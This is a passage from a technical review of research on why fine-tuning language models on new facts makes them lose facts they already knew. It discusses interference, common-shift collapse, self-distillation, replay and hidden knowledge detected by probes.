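Here m is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer before training, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and g is a decreasing function. A fact with twice the lead should withstand four times as many new facts of the same kind.

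At a fixed number of facts, this gives the right order for the four kinds of name. It fails when we use the measured similarities to compare training sets of different sizes. For a million identifiers, S is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it is about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of only 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places.

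A likely reason is that much of the 0.45 comes from a component that nearly all of the model's vectors share. The countries were about equally common in the training data, so pushes along this component towards one country would mostly cancel pushes towards the others. The damage would then come from the overlap between a name and particular cities beyond what all the vectors share. Kaplan and colleagues' formula omits this cancellation because they derive it for answers that never repeat, and they use it only to rank cases.

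The derivation also assumes the keys stay fixed, but in the experiment they moved. At a middle layer, the vectors for old places shifted by about 5 percent in cosine distance while the model learned the question format. They shifted no further with identifiers, but with name-like places the shift grew to about 11 percent, and their vectors also moved relative to one another.

The formula also doesn't explain why ten facts did more harm than 500 in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment, because a larger M can only increase S. Their learning rate was 20 times as high as Kaplan and colleagues', and in the ten-fact run about ten updates all pushed the model towards the same few answers. That systematic push probably caused most of the harm in that run.

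### When a model runs out of room

Capacity limits what some models can learn without forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small transformers on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English text. A model with 6 million parameters that had seen 20 tokens of text per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English as it improved at Spanish. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. Larger models that started out as good at English as smaller ones forgot less of it.

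These are measurements of how well a model predicts text in a whole language, and a few thousand facts take up far less room than a language does. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, the small Qwen model could hold 3 billion bits. If each of Kaplan and colleagues' 8,000 new facts needed 20 bits, enough to pick one answer out of a million, together they would need 160,000 bits, or about 0.005 percent of that capacity. Even if the model was full, making room for them shouldn't have made it forget 15 percent of the facts it knew best. Ten facts would take up an even smaller share of a model with 8 billion parameters.

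If limited capacity were the problem, larger models should also lose less accuracy. When Dang and colleagues made all the training facts about one attribute new, accuracy on that attribute fell by about 50 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, 81 percent in Qwen3-8B and 74 percent in Qwen2.5-32B, compared with training only on known facts. These results give no sign that size protects against the damage. They don't show that size makes it worse either, because the two largest models were trained with a lower learning rate and fewer passes through the data.

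Model size may matter indirectly. Random vectors overlap more in a space with fewer dimensions. The typical overlap is about 1/8 in 64 dimensions and 1/40 in 1,600. A small model has to pack its keys more closely, so each new fact disturbs more old ones. Limited capacity would then be one cause of interference, rather than a competing explanation for the damage.

### Feed-forward memory or attention

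Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about roughly 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its predictions about the original people became almost as bad as guesses based only on how common each answer was overall, although it had learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model on people it had already seen but only half learned, its accuracy on them rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent, without such a collapse.

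This damage came before the new knowledge, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' runs the two arrived together. One reason may be that Zucchet and colleagues' model began with confident wrong answers about the new people. The gap between the target and the model's own answer was then large from the first step, and so was the push on everything else. Kaplan and colleagues' data also contained one known fact for every new one, which would have counteracted the early pushes. (The collapse isn't always final: Palit and colleagues saw recall of old facts return while training on the new ones continued.)

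Because the attention patterns in their transformer had stayed stable, Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the damage occurred in the feed-forward layers. They built a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no attention, and trained it to match each of 8,192 random vectors to one of 30 answers. Fine-tuning it on new pairs reproduced the main results, including the early collapse. A model can therefore lose facts this way without any change in attention.

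The freezing experiments of Kaplan and colleagues also support this conclusion, but less strongly than they first appear to. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training everything, while training only attention did little damage but taught the model almost no new facts. When the researchers trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, the model forgot more when it learned more. Training only the matrices that lead into these layers taught the model 24 percent of the new facts and left 88 percent of the held-out facts intact. Training only the matrix that leads out of them taught it 9 percent and left 92 percent intact. Freezing part of the model therefore seems to protect old facts mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones. Attention layers can do this damage too. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention matrices caused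 forgetting, and the researchers avoided it only by training a single one.

Dang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models attend less to the name in a question after learning new facts. Both this finding and the stable attention in Zucchet and colleagues' transformer can be true, because the two groups made different comparisons. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model over time, while Dang and colleagues compared a model trained on new facts with one trained on known facts. Training on known facts increases attention to names, so some of the decline Dang and colleagues report may reflect the absence of that increase. Their models were also learning to answer questions, while Zucchet and colleagues' transformer continued training on the same kind of text as before.

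Dang and colleagues' main causal test is also inconclusive. Their penalty on changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage, but those outputs depend both on which tokens the layers attend to and on the vectors they copy from those tokens. Earlier feed-forward layers wrote those vectors, so the penalty also restrains most of the feed-forward layers.

Both accounts could describe one process, in which learning a new fact changes feed-forward weights and so alters the vectors of similar names. Later attention layers would then respond less to those vectors, and the model would rely more on the rest of the question. To test this, researchers could put the original model's attention patterns into a fine-tuned model and see how many lost answers return. Zucchet and colleagues transplanted attention patterns to study pre-training, but not to study why fine-tuned models lose answers.

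### Limiting changes in the output

If new facts do damage by pushing up rival answers, a method that limits those pushes should work better than one that merely keeps the weights from moving far. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher". Then they trained on known and new facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

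loss = −log p(target) + λ × KL(teacher's predictions, model's predictions)

The penalty applies to the training questions themselves, but the model can still learn the new answers. With λ = 1 and no adjustment of the probabilities, the loss is lowest when the model's prediction is halfway between the teacher's prediction and certainty about the target. Suppose that, when asked where Bergadena is, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.60 to Italy, 0.38 to Spain and 0.02 to Greece, and the target is Greece. The best prediction is then 0.51 for Greece, 0.30 for Italy and 0.19 for Spain.

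The model answers Greece, as intended, after the logit of Greece has risen by only 3.9 relative to the alternatives. Ordinary training would keep raising it, and reaching a probability of 0.99 requires a rise of 8.5. The smaller rise has less effect on Milan.

The table compares self-distillation at its default setting with methods that restrict the weights, each at its best setting. It gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes mainly to the weights that matter most for a sample of known facts.

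| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, but also reduced the learning of new facts by about one point. It kept the vectors of old places from moving more than the 5 percent that comes with learning the format. In a separate test, applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens that the teacher considered most probable at each position worked about as well as the full version. With 76 random tokens, the model lost as much as under ordinary fine-tuning. Training therefore has to preserve the relative probabilities of plausible answers, which are what interference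 should damage.

The researchers also tried the method on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and replies in which facts are only incidental. During ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples, accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82 to 87 percent, then fell to 79.5. Self-distillation ended at 85 percent and attention-only training at 86. A language model judge preferred the self-distilled model's replies to reference replies 52 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, 47 for attention-only training and 39 for the model before training. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is 13 answers. The effect is in the same direction as in the main experiment, but its size on realistic data is uncertain.

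### Going over old material

Replay, which adds old material to the new training data, has had mixed results. Zucchet and colleagues found that it only partly prevented the early collapse but helped the model recover old facts later. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting by using text the model had written itself. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the start-of-text marker, and it produced passages resembling its pre-training data, such as the beginning of a medical article or a computer program. While fine-tuning the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, they penalized changes in its predictions on those passages. Its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell.

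Penalizing changes in the model's predictions mattered as much as replaying old text. When Marek and colleagues trained the model on another developer's pre-training text without the penalty, it forgot more than it did with no replay. They suspect this happened because the model also had to learn the unfamiliar text. With the penalty, the same text limited forgetting as well as the model's own pre-training text did.

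Replay also made it possible to train at a high learning rate and still keep most of the model's old abilities. Without replay, lowering the rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps. However, the researchers measured average performance on text and multiple-choice tests. A model writing freely will rarely mention an obscure place or person, so replaying its own text may protect common knowledge much better than rare facts.

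The order of the training data also matters. Dang and colleagues ended some training runs with a few known facts, which made up 5 to 20 percent of the data. At 20 percent, accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and even at 5 percent, this order worked much better than training on the same examples in random order. The facts at the end were not in the test, so they can't have supplied the missing answers. This result is hard to reconcile with displacement, because training on one fact wouldn't restore an overwritten answer to another.

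### Training only on what the model knows

The most cautious remedy is to remove new facts from the training data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied this to ordinary instructions with long replies. Their method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each reply into separate claims and has another language model write five questions about each factual claim. The model to be trained answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The other language model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

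The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 such examples and checked its descriptions of 500 people against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 56 percent of the claims when the model was trained on the rewritten replies, compared with 36 percent when it was trained on the originals. On a broader set of 500 subjects, checked against web search results, the share of supported claims was 84 percent, compared with 77 percent. Scores on coding, mathematics and other general tests were about one point lower on average.

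Much of the improvement came from the model saying less. It declined to describe 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the number of supported claims fell by half. A second score, which counts a refusal as fully correct, rose from 34 to 76. For the 248 people the model did describe, that score works out to an average of about 52, and these people are probably better known than the ones it declined to describe.

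Another experiment by Becker and colleagues bears more directly on the explanations. They kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data the same, and varied only the factual claims in the other 1,777 replies.

| Known share of factual claims in training | People declined, out of 500 | Supported claims about people (%) | Supported claims about other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 | 84.7 |
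| 50 | 13 | 39.5 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 | 79.0 |

Both training sets contained the same number of refusals, but the model declined to answer about 214 people when it knew all the claims in its training replies, and only 13 when it knew half of them. Cloned answering predicts this, because a model trained to state things it doesn't know keeps doing so. Interference explains a different failure, the loss of answers the model used to have. Becker and colleagues didn't measure that loss, since they didn't test the same facts before and after training. New facts can evidently cause both failures, which would also explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm in relations far from the training data, while the losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured depended strongly on the names.

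The two failures need different remedies. Self-distillation protects old answers while the model learns new ones, but it doesn't teach the model when to decline. Recall Rewrite does, but it also made the model decline some questions about well-known subjects. It can't add facts, because it deletes every claim the model doesn't already know.

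## Whether a lost fact is erased or only out of reach

When a model answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning, its weights may no longer hold the fact, or they may still hold it while the model ranks another answer higher. Kaplan and colleagues leave this open for the losses they measured. They write that interference may damage the route by which a model recalls a fact without erasing the fact. If the fact is still stored, the answer can return after a change that contains no information about it, but if the fact has been erased, the model has to be taught it again.

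Most tests try to recover a lost answer without supplying it. If the answer returns, the model must have stored it all along. Researchers can reword the question, retrain the model briefly on other old facts, check where the right answer ranks among plausible alternatives, or train a probe to pick out the right answer from the model's internal vectors. Failure to recover the answer is much weaker evidence that it was erased, because another method may still recover it.

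Some apparent losses come from how the model presents its answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) sorted the questions that a model answered correctly before supervised fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. In most cases, the problem was the answer's format or length rather than a clearly incorrect fact.

### Old answers that return after a little retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and then on questions about them until it answered nearly all correctly. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

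The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100 percent of the other half right, and the copy from the end still got 96 percent. One invented person's birthday or employer reveals next to nothing about another's, so the retraining can't have supplied these answers.

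Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it has stored to a particular task. That term describes the problem more than it explains it, but they also traced the early damage mainly to the bottom layers, those closest to the input. Freezing these layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent, and the model still learned about the new people. Keeping a fifth of the old data in the training mix raised accuracy to 77 percent.

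### A collapse that reverses on its own

In that experiment, the old answers came back only after the researchers reintroduced some old material. Palit and colleagues saw old answers return without reintroducing any old material. They invented two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, and divided the possible values of each attribute between the groups, so people in group A might come from Boston or Denver and people in group B from Lyon or Porto. A small eight-layer transformer learned all these facts perfectly, and the researchers then trained it only on 500 new people.

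When the new people had values from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When they had values only from B's half, recall for group A fell to 12 percent within about 50 steps, while recall for group B hardly fell. Group A's recall partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined.

Even at the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first among the values in its own half for 86 percent of group A's facts. For someone from Boston, for example, the model still ranked Boston above Denver, but it now ranked Lyon above both.

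### How one shift hides many facts

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a two-layer model. Its keys all share a component, so any two overlap by about α. The first layer turns a key k into a hidden vector, h = W1 k. Normalization rescales h to a fixed length, and a second matrix, W2, turns the result into logits for 32 possible answers. As in the transformer, the answers fall into two halves, and the new facts use only B's half.

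Let δ(b) be the error signal of new fact b, the direction in which its hidden vector would have to move to raise the loss. A step on the new facts changes W1, and this moves the hidden vector of old fact a by

change in h(a) = −η × average over b of (k(b) · k(a)) δ(b)

This is the overlap from the single-step formula again. Since k(b) · k(a) is close to α for every pair, it can come out of the average:

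change in h(a) ≈ −η × α × (average of δ(b))

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so all old facts move in the same direction by the same amount (the common shift).

The shift does harm only if the error signals have a direction in common. Before fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves, while all the correct answers lie in one. Some new facts push towards Lyon and others towards Porto, which largely cancels out, but all of them push away from Boston and Denver. If the new answers come from both halves, the push away from Boston and Denver largely cancels too. In the simulation, the old vectors then moved nearly as far as when the new answers came from one half, but the push towards B's half was ten times smaller.

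Suppose the logits for someone from Boston are 6 for Boston, 3 for Denver, 2 for Lyon and 1 for Porto. If the shift adds 5 to both Lyon and Porto, Lyon becomes the top answer, with 7 to Boston's 6. Boston is still 3 ahead of Denver, and subtracting 5 from Lyon and Porto for every old fact would make Boston the top answer again.

Normalization makes the collapse worse because it fixes the vector's total length, so a longer shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. At the lowest point of the simulated collapse, the individual parts had lost about a third of their length, and 82 percent of the predictions for group A fell in the half with the new answers. The model favoured the most common new answers. Only 17 percent of the predictions for group A were right, although the right answer still ranked first within its own half in 93 percent of cases.

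Pletenev and colleagues' model gave certain answers too often, even to questions it had always answered correctly. Blind guessing can't explain this, but a shift toward those answers on all questions could, because it can overturn a known answer whose lead over the alternatives is small enough. Nobody has tested for such a shift in their model, and ten randomly chosen answers have less in common than the ones Palit and colleagues deliberately put in one half.

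### Why the shift reverses

Palit and colleagues also derive an equation for the length s of the common shift over time. It assumes that all new facts have the same shared part, of length s, and an individual part of the same length σ:

rate of change of s = α√d × σ × (σ × shared margin − s × individual margin) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the vectors. The shared margin is how much more the shared direction supports the correct new answers than it supports the model's current predictions. The individual margin is the same quantity for the individual parts. Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so the shift grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

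At the start, s is zero and the shared margin is positive, because moving towards B's half improves the predictions for all the new people. That margin soon drops to almost nothing. Moving along the shared direction can bring the model to the right half, but it can't make the model favour Lyon over Porto for one person and Porto over Lyon for another.

The shift keeps growing anyway, because the individual margin is negative at this stage. The model confidently connects each new name with some wrong answer, and a longer shared part weakens that connection. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which person, the individual margin turns positive. The large shift then interferes with correct answers about the new people, so training reduces it. Because the old facts share the shift, reducing it also brings back their answers.

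Without normalization, a longer shared part doesn't weaken the individual parts, and the second term disappears. Nothing then reverses the shift, and in the simulation the collapse was permanent.

The reversal comes late because the model learns individual facts slowly. A new fact's own error affects its hidden vector with a weight of one over the number of new facts, while the part the errors share affects every vector with a weight of α. With the simulation's 128 new facts and α of 0.5, the shared part has 64 times the weight. In the small transformer, the collapse reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned 36 to 44 percent of the new facts by then. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

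With only 125 new people, the collapse was shallower, and it reached its lowest point when the model already knew 89 percent of the new facts. A model can therefore have learned nearly all of a small training set and still be at the lowest point of the collapse. Pletenev and colleagues' ten-fact run may have done more harm than the longer ones partly because it stopped at such a point, before any recovery. Testing the model throughout each run would show whether known answers disappear and come back. Continuing the ten-fact run might not restore them, because the training signal that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts vanish.

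### The slower loss of individual facts

The overlap between two keys is only roughly α, so an old fact overlaps a little more with some new facts than with others. These differences move its hidden vector in a direction specific to that fact, which Palit and colleagues call fact-specific drift. The same kind of interference made name-like places much more harmful than random identifiers. When the simulated model got one of group A's facts wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

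Each step of drift is small, but no term in the equations counteracts it, so it accumulates as long as the new facts produce errors. Recall of Group B's facts falls mainly because of drift, since the common shift favours the half that contains their answers. Removing that shift hardly improved their recall.

A remedy for the collapse therefore doesn't necessarily prevent lasting losses. Removing the shared direction from every training step of the two-layer model prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45 percent of group A's facts, compared with 51 percent without the correction. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts in the two-layer model raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 percent, but their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent. Replayed facts counteract the shift for all old facts but do little about drift. This may be why Dang and colleagues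 could restore answers by training on a few unrelated known facts at the end of a run.

### Removing the shift from trained models

To test whether the common shift causes the collapse in the small transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated how much the logits for each attribute had changed on average across the people in group A. They subtracted this average change from each person's logits. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. An average over 2,000 people can't contain each person's answer, so the model must still have been storing those answers.

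With only the average change kept, recall still collapsed and recovered, but it fell less far. The average change brings the correct answers for many old facts close to being outscored by wrong ones, and the remaining change lowers some of them past that point. In a second version of the transformer, which also had feed-forward layers, subtracting the average change raised recall at its lowest point from 53 to 99 percent.

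The researchers also examined how much of the shift came from each group of weights. In the version with feed-forward layers, the weights that determine where attention goes accounted for 3 percent. The feed-forward layers and the attention weights that determine what is copied accounted for nearly all the rest, in about equal parts. In this model, at least, the collapse of known answers did not happen because the model had stopped attending to names.

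The last test used OLMo 2 1B, an open model pre-trained on real text. The researchers tracked 422 facts it had learned in pre-training, such as where companies have their headquarters. In one run, they taught it randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for invented people. In another, they taught it the manufacturers of little-known real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

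A pre-trained model answers questions in many formats, so there is no single set of logits to average, and the researchers worked on the weights instead. For each of the 112 matrices in the transformer's layers, they took the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest single direction, which held about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the run with 250 invented people and the run with real products. Before fine-tuning, the model got 87 percent of the old facts right.

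| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, largest direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

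Removing one direction brought back most of the lost answers. Comparing this with removing a random direction is a weak test, because a typical input has almost no component along a random direction. Removing the second-largest direction would have been a stronger test.

The edit also made the model lose many of the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing edited and unedited models that knew equally many new facts. In the run with real products, when both models knew 21 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 81 percent. At 34 percent of the new facts, the figures were 88 and 73 percent, and at 66 percent they were 79 and 72 percent.

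### Why recall returned for invented people but not for products

When the facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed while the model had still learned almost none of the new ones. It then partly recovered before gradually declining again. With four times as many people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer. When the facts were about real products, recall did not recover, and the model kept losing old answers even after it had learned every new fact.

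Palit and colleagues attribute this to how much the model can infer from the names. The model can't infer where an invented person works from the person's name. Once the shared direction has made employers in general more likely, it can't help further, and the model has to learn each person's employer separately. The model can narrow down a product's manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose among manufacturers, and training never reverses it. If this is right, the patterns that help a model generalize to new facts can also keep it from recalling old ones.

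The edit supports part of this explanation. It raised recall of the old facts from 55 to 79 percent at step 400 of the run with products, which means that much of the steady decline was a shift that could still be removed. But the researchers acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differed in other ways: one had four relations, while the other had a single relation that also occurred among the old facts. They tested only one pre-trained model. They call their two-layer model deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, although they think the collapse may be more general.

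### Undoing most of the change to the weights

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, undid a much larger part of fine-tuning. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about places, and sorted the training facts by how often the original model got them right. Performance peaked at 240 training questions and was often much worse at 1,920. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on facts it had never got right, its accuracy on other facts was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 questions than with 240.

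They then ranked this model's weights by how much each had changed and reset the most changed ones to their original values. The table shows the results after training on 1,920 questions. Accuracy is averaged over five groups of test facts, from never known to well known, and all figures are percentages.

| Weights restored | Share of the total change undone | Accuracy after training on facts never answered correctly | Accuracy after training on facts usually answered correctly |
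|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45.0 | 55.2 |
| 1 | 71 | 46.7 | 55.9 |
| 5 | 82 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| 20 | 92 | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| 40 | 96 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| 60 | 99 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

For the model trained on facts it had never known, undoing 96 percent of the change raised accuracy by more than 10 points, to the level it had after training on 240 questions about such facts. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 percent of the updates add nothing to the model's knowledge. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, so the model didn't need the undone changes to learn the new facts either.

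Ye and colleagues' result shows that most of the damage and most of the benefit of fine-tuning lie in different parts of the weight change, much as Sun and colleagues found for priming. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still stored the answers it had lost, because returning a weight to its original value can bring back information that training had erased. The edit to OLMo is less open to this objection, because one direction per matrix has little room to store separate answers to hundreds of questions.

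The safe amount to restore also depends on the training data. Restoring 40 percent of the weights worked best for a model trained on facts the original had never known, but it cut accuracy to 7 percent for a model trained on facts the original had answered correctly between half and three quarters of the time. The near-zero scores at 60 percent may also reflect knowledge that is out of reach rather than erased. At that setting, 99 percent of the change is undone, so the model is almost the original Llama, which tends to continue a prompt with words such as "the" rather than a bare answer.

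### Gains from answers the model already had

A model can also start giving a right answer without having just learned the fact. In the first 25 to 30 steps of both OLMo runs, before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose from 87 to about 93 percent, although the training data contained none of them. At the start, the model's most probable next token was wrong for 54 of the 422 facts. For 47 of these, the right answer was already the most probable of the possible answers for the relation, but a word that wasn't a possible answer was more probable still.

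Every fact that became correct during the rise was one of these 47. In the training texts, the answer always came directly after the relation, so the model learned to put an answer there. This made answers in general more probable without changing which of them the model preferred. Some of the positive shifts in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment may have the same cause.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for similar gains in the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The study compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their trained versions. One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and another was to judge simple statements about diverse facts. The next table shows how often a true statement got a higher score than a false one, as a percentage converted from the study's sensitivity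 measure. Chance is 50 percent.

| Statements | Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse facts | OLMo 2 7B | 94 | 90 | 89 |
| Diverse facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| Negated | OLMo 2 7B | 100 | 71 | 99 |
| Negated | Apertus 1.5 8B | 100 | 27 | 100 |

On the negated statements, a probe could read the truth perfectly from both base models, but the models' answers reflected it only after fine-tuning. On the diverse facts, the answers were already close to what the probe could read, and they changed little. Training thus improved answers mainly where the models already represented more of the truth than their answers showed.

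In some models, a gap of this sort comes only from a bias towards one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered yes whenever it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and so scored exactly 50 percent. The correct verdict was present inside the model and was lost only in the last step. A bias can't explain the 27 percent for Apertus, however, because a general preference for "False" lowers the scores of true and false statements alike without changing their order, and this model ranked them in the wrong order.

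To find out where the change had occurred, Laubrock copied internal vectors between the base and fine-tuned versions. For the negated statements, the vectors at the words after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onward. But in OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned vectors for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement. So fine-tuning had changed both how this model represented the statement and how it used that representation to answer.

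Fine-tuning can also make answers worse while the information remains in the model. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, later training lowered the accuracy of their answers on average, although probes could still separate the texts well. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data made its answers nearly perfect on other news texts from the same source. The same training made its answers on short chat messages less accurate than chance, because the features that identify AI-written news don't work for chat. All these tasks involve judging a text in the prompt, so they show what can happen to a model's answers but not how often it happens when a model recalls facts.

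### Answers that a thousand attempts don't produce

For recalled facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model holds than it expresses. They gave three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the right one if it was missing. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher score:

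K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe on the model's internal vectors. If K is higher with the probe than with any output-based score, the researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

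One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. In 1,000 attempts, the model sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The right answers ranked above wrong ones in 3 of 8 comparisons by probability and in all 8 by the probe's score.

Across the three models, K was on average 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best score based on the output. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This is less likely to happen by chance when there are more wrong answers, since a random score would rank the right answer above ten wrong ones 1 time in 11, but above a hundred only 1 time in 101.

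Ranking a right answer first is also easier than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, but it reached 32.0 percent when they added the right answer to the list.

Larger models seem to store most of the facts they are asked about. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored over 95 percent of them. When these models failed to answer correctly, they had usually stored the fact but couldn't recall it. These failures were concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual order of subject and answer. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so models probably store a smaller share of obscure ones.

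A model can hold an answer that it doesn't give in a thousand attempts, so repeatedly sampling the original model can't prove that it lacked a fact labelled Unknown. A probe trained on other facts, or a ranking of the right answer among plausible alternatives, would detect some of the answers that sampling misses.
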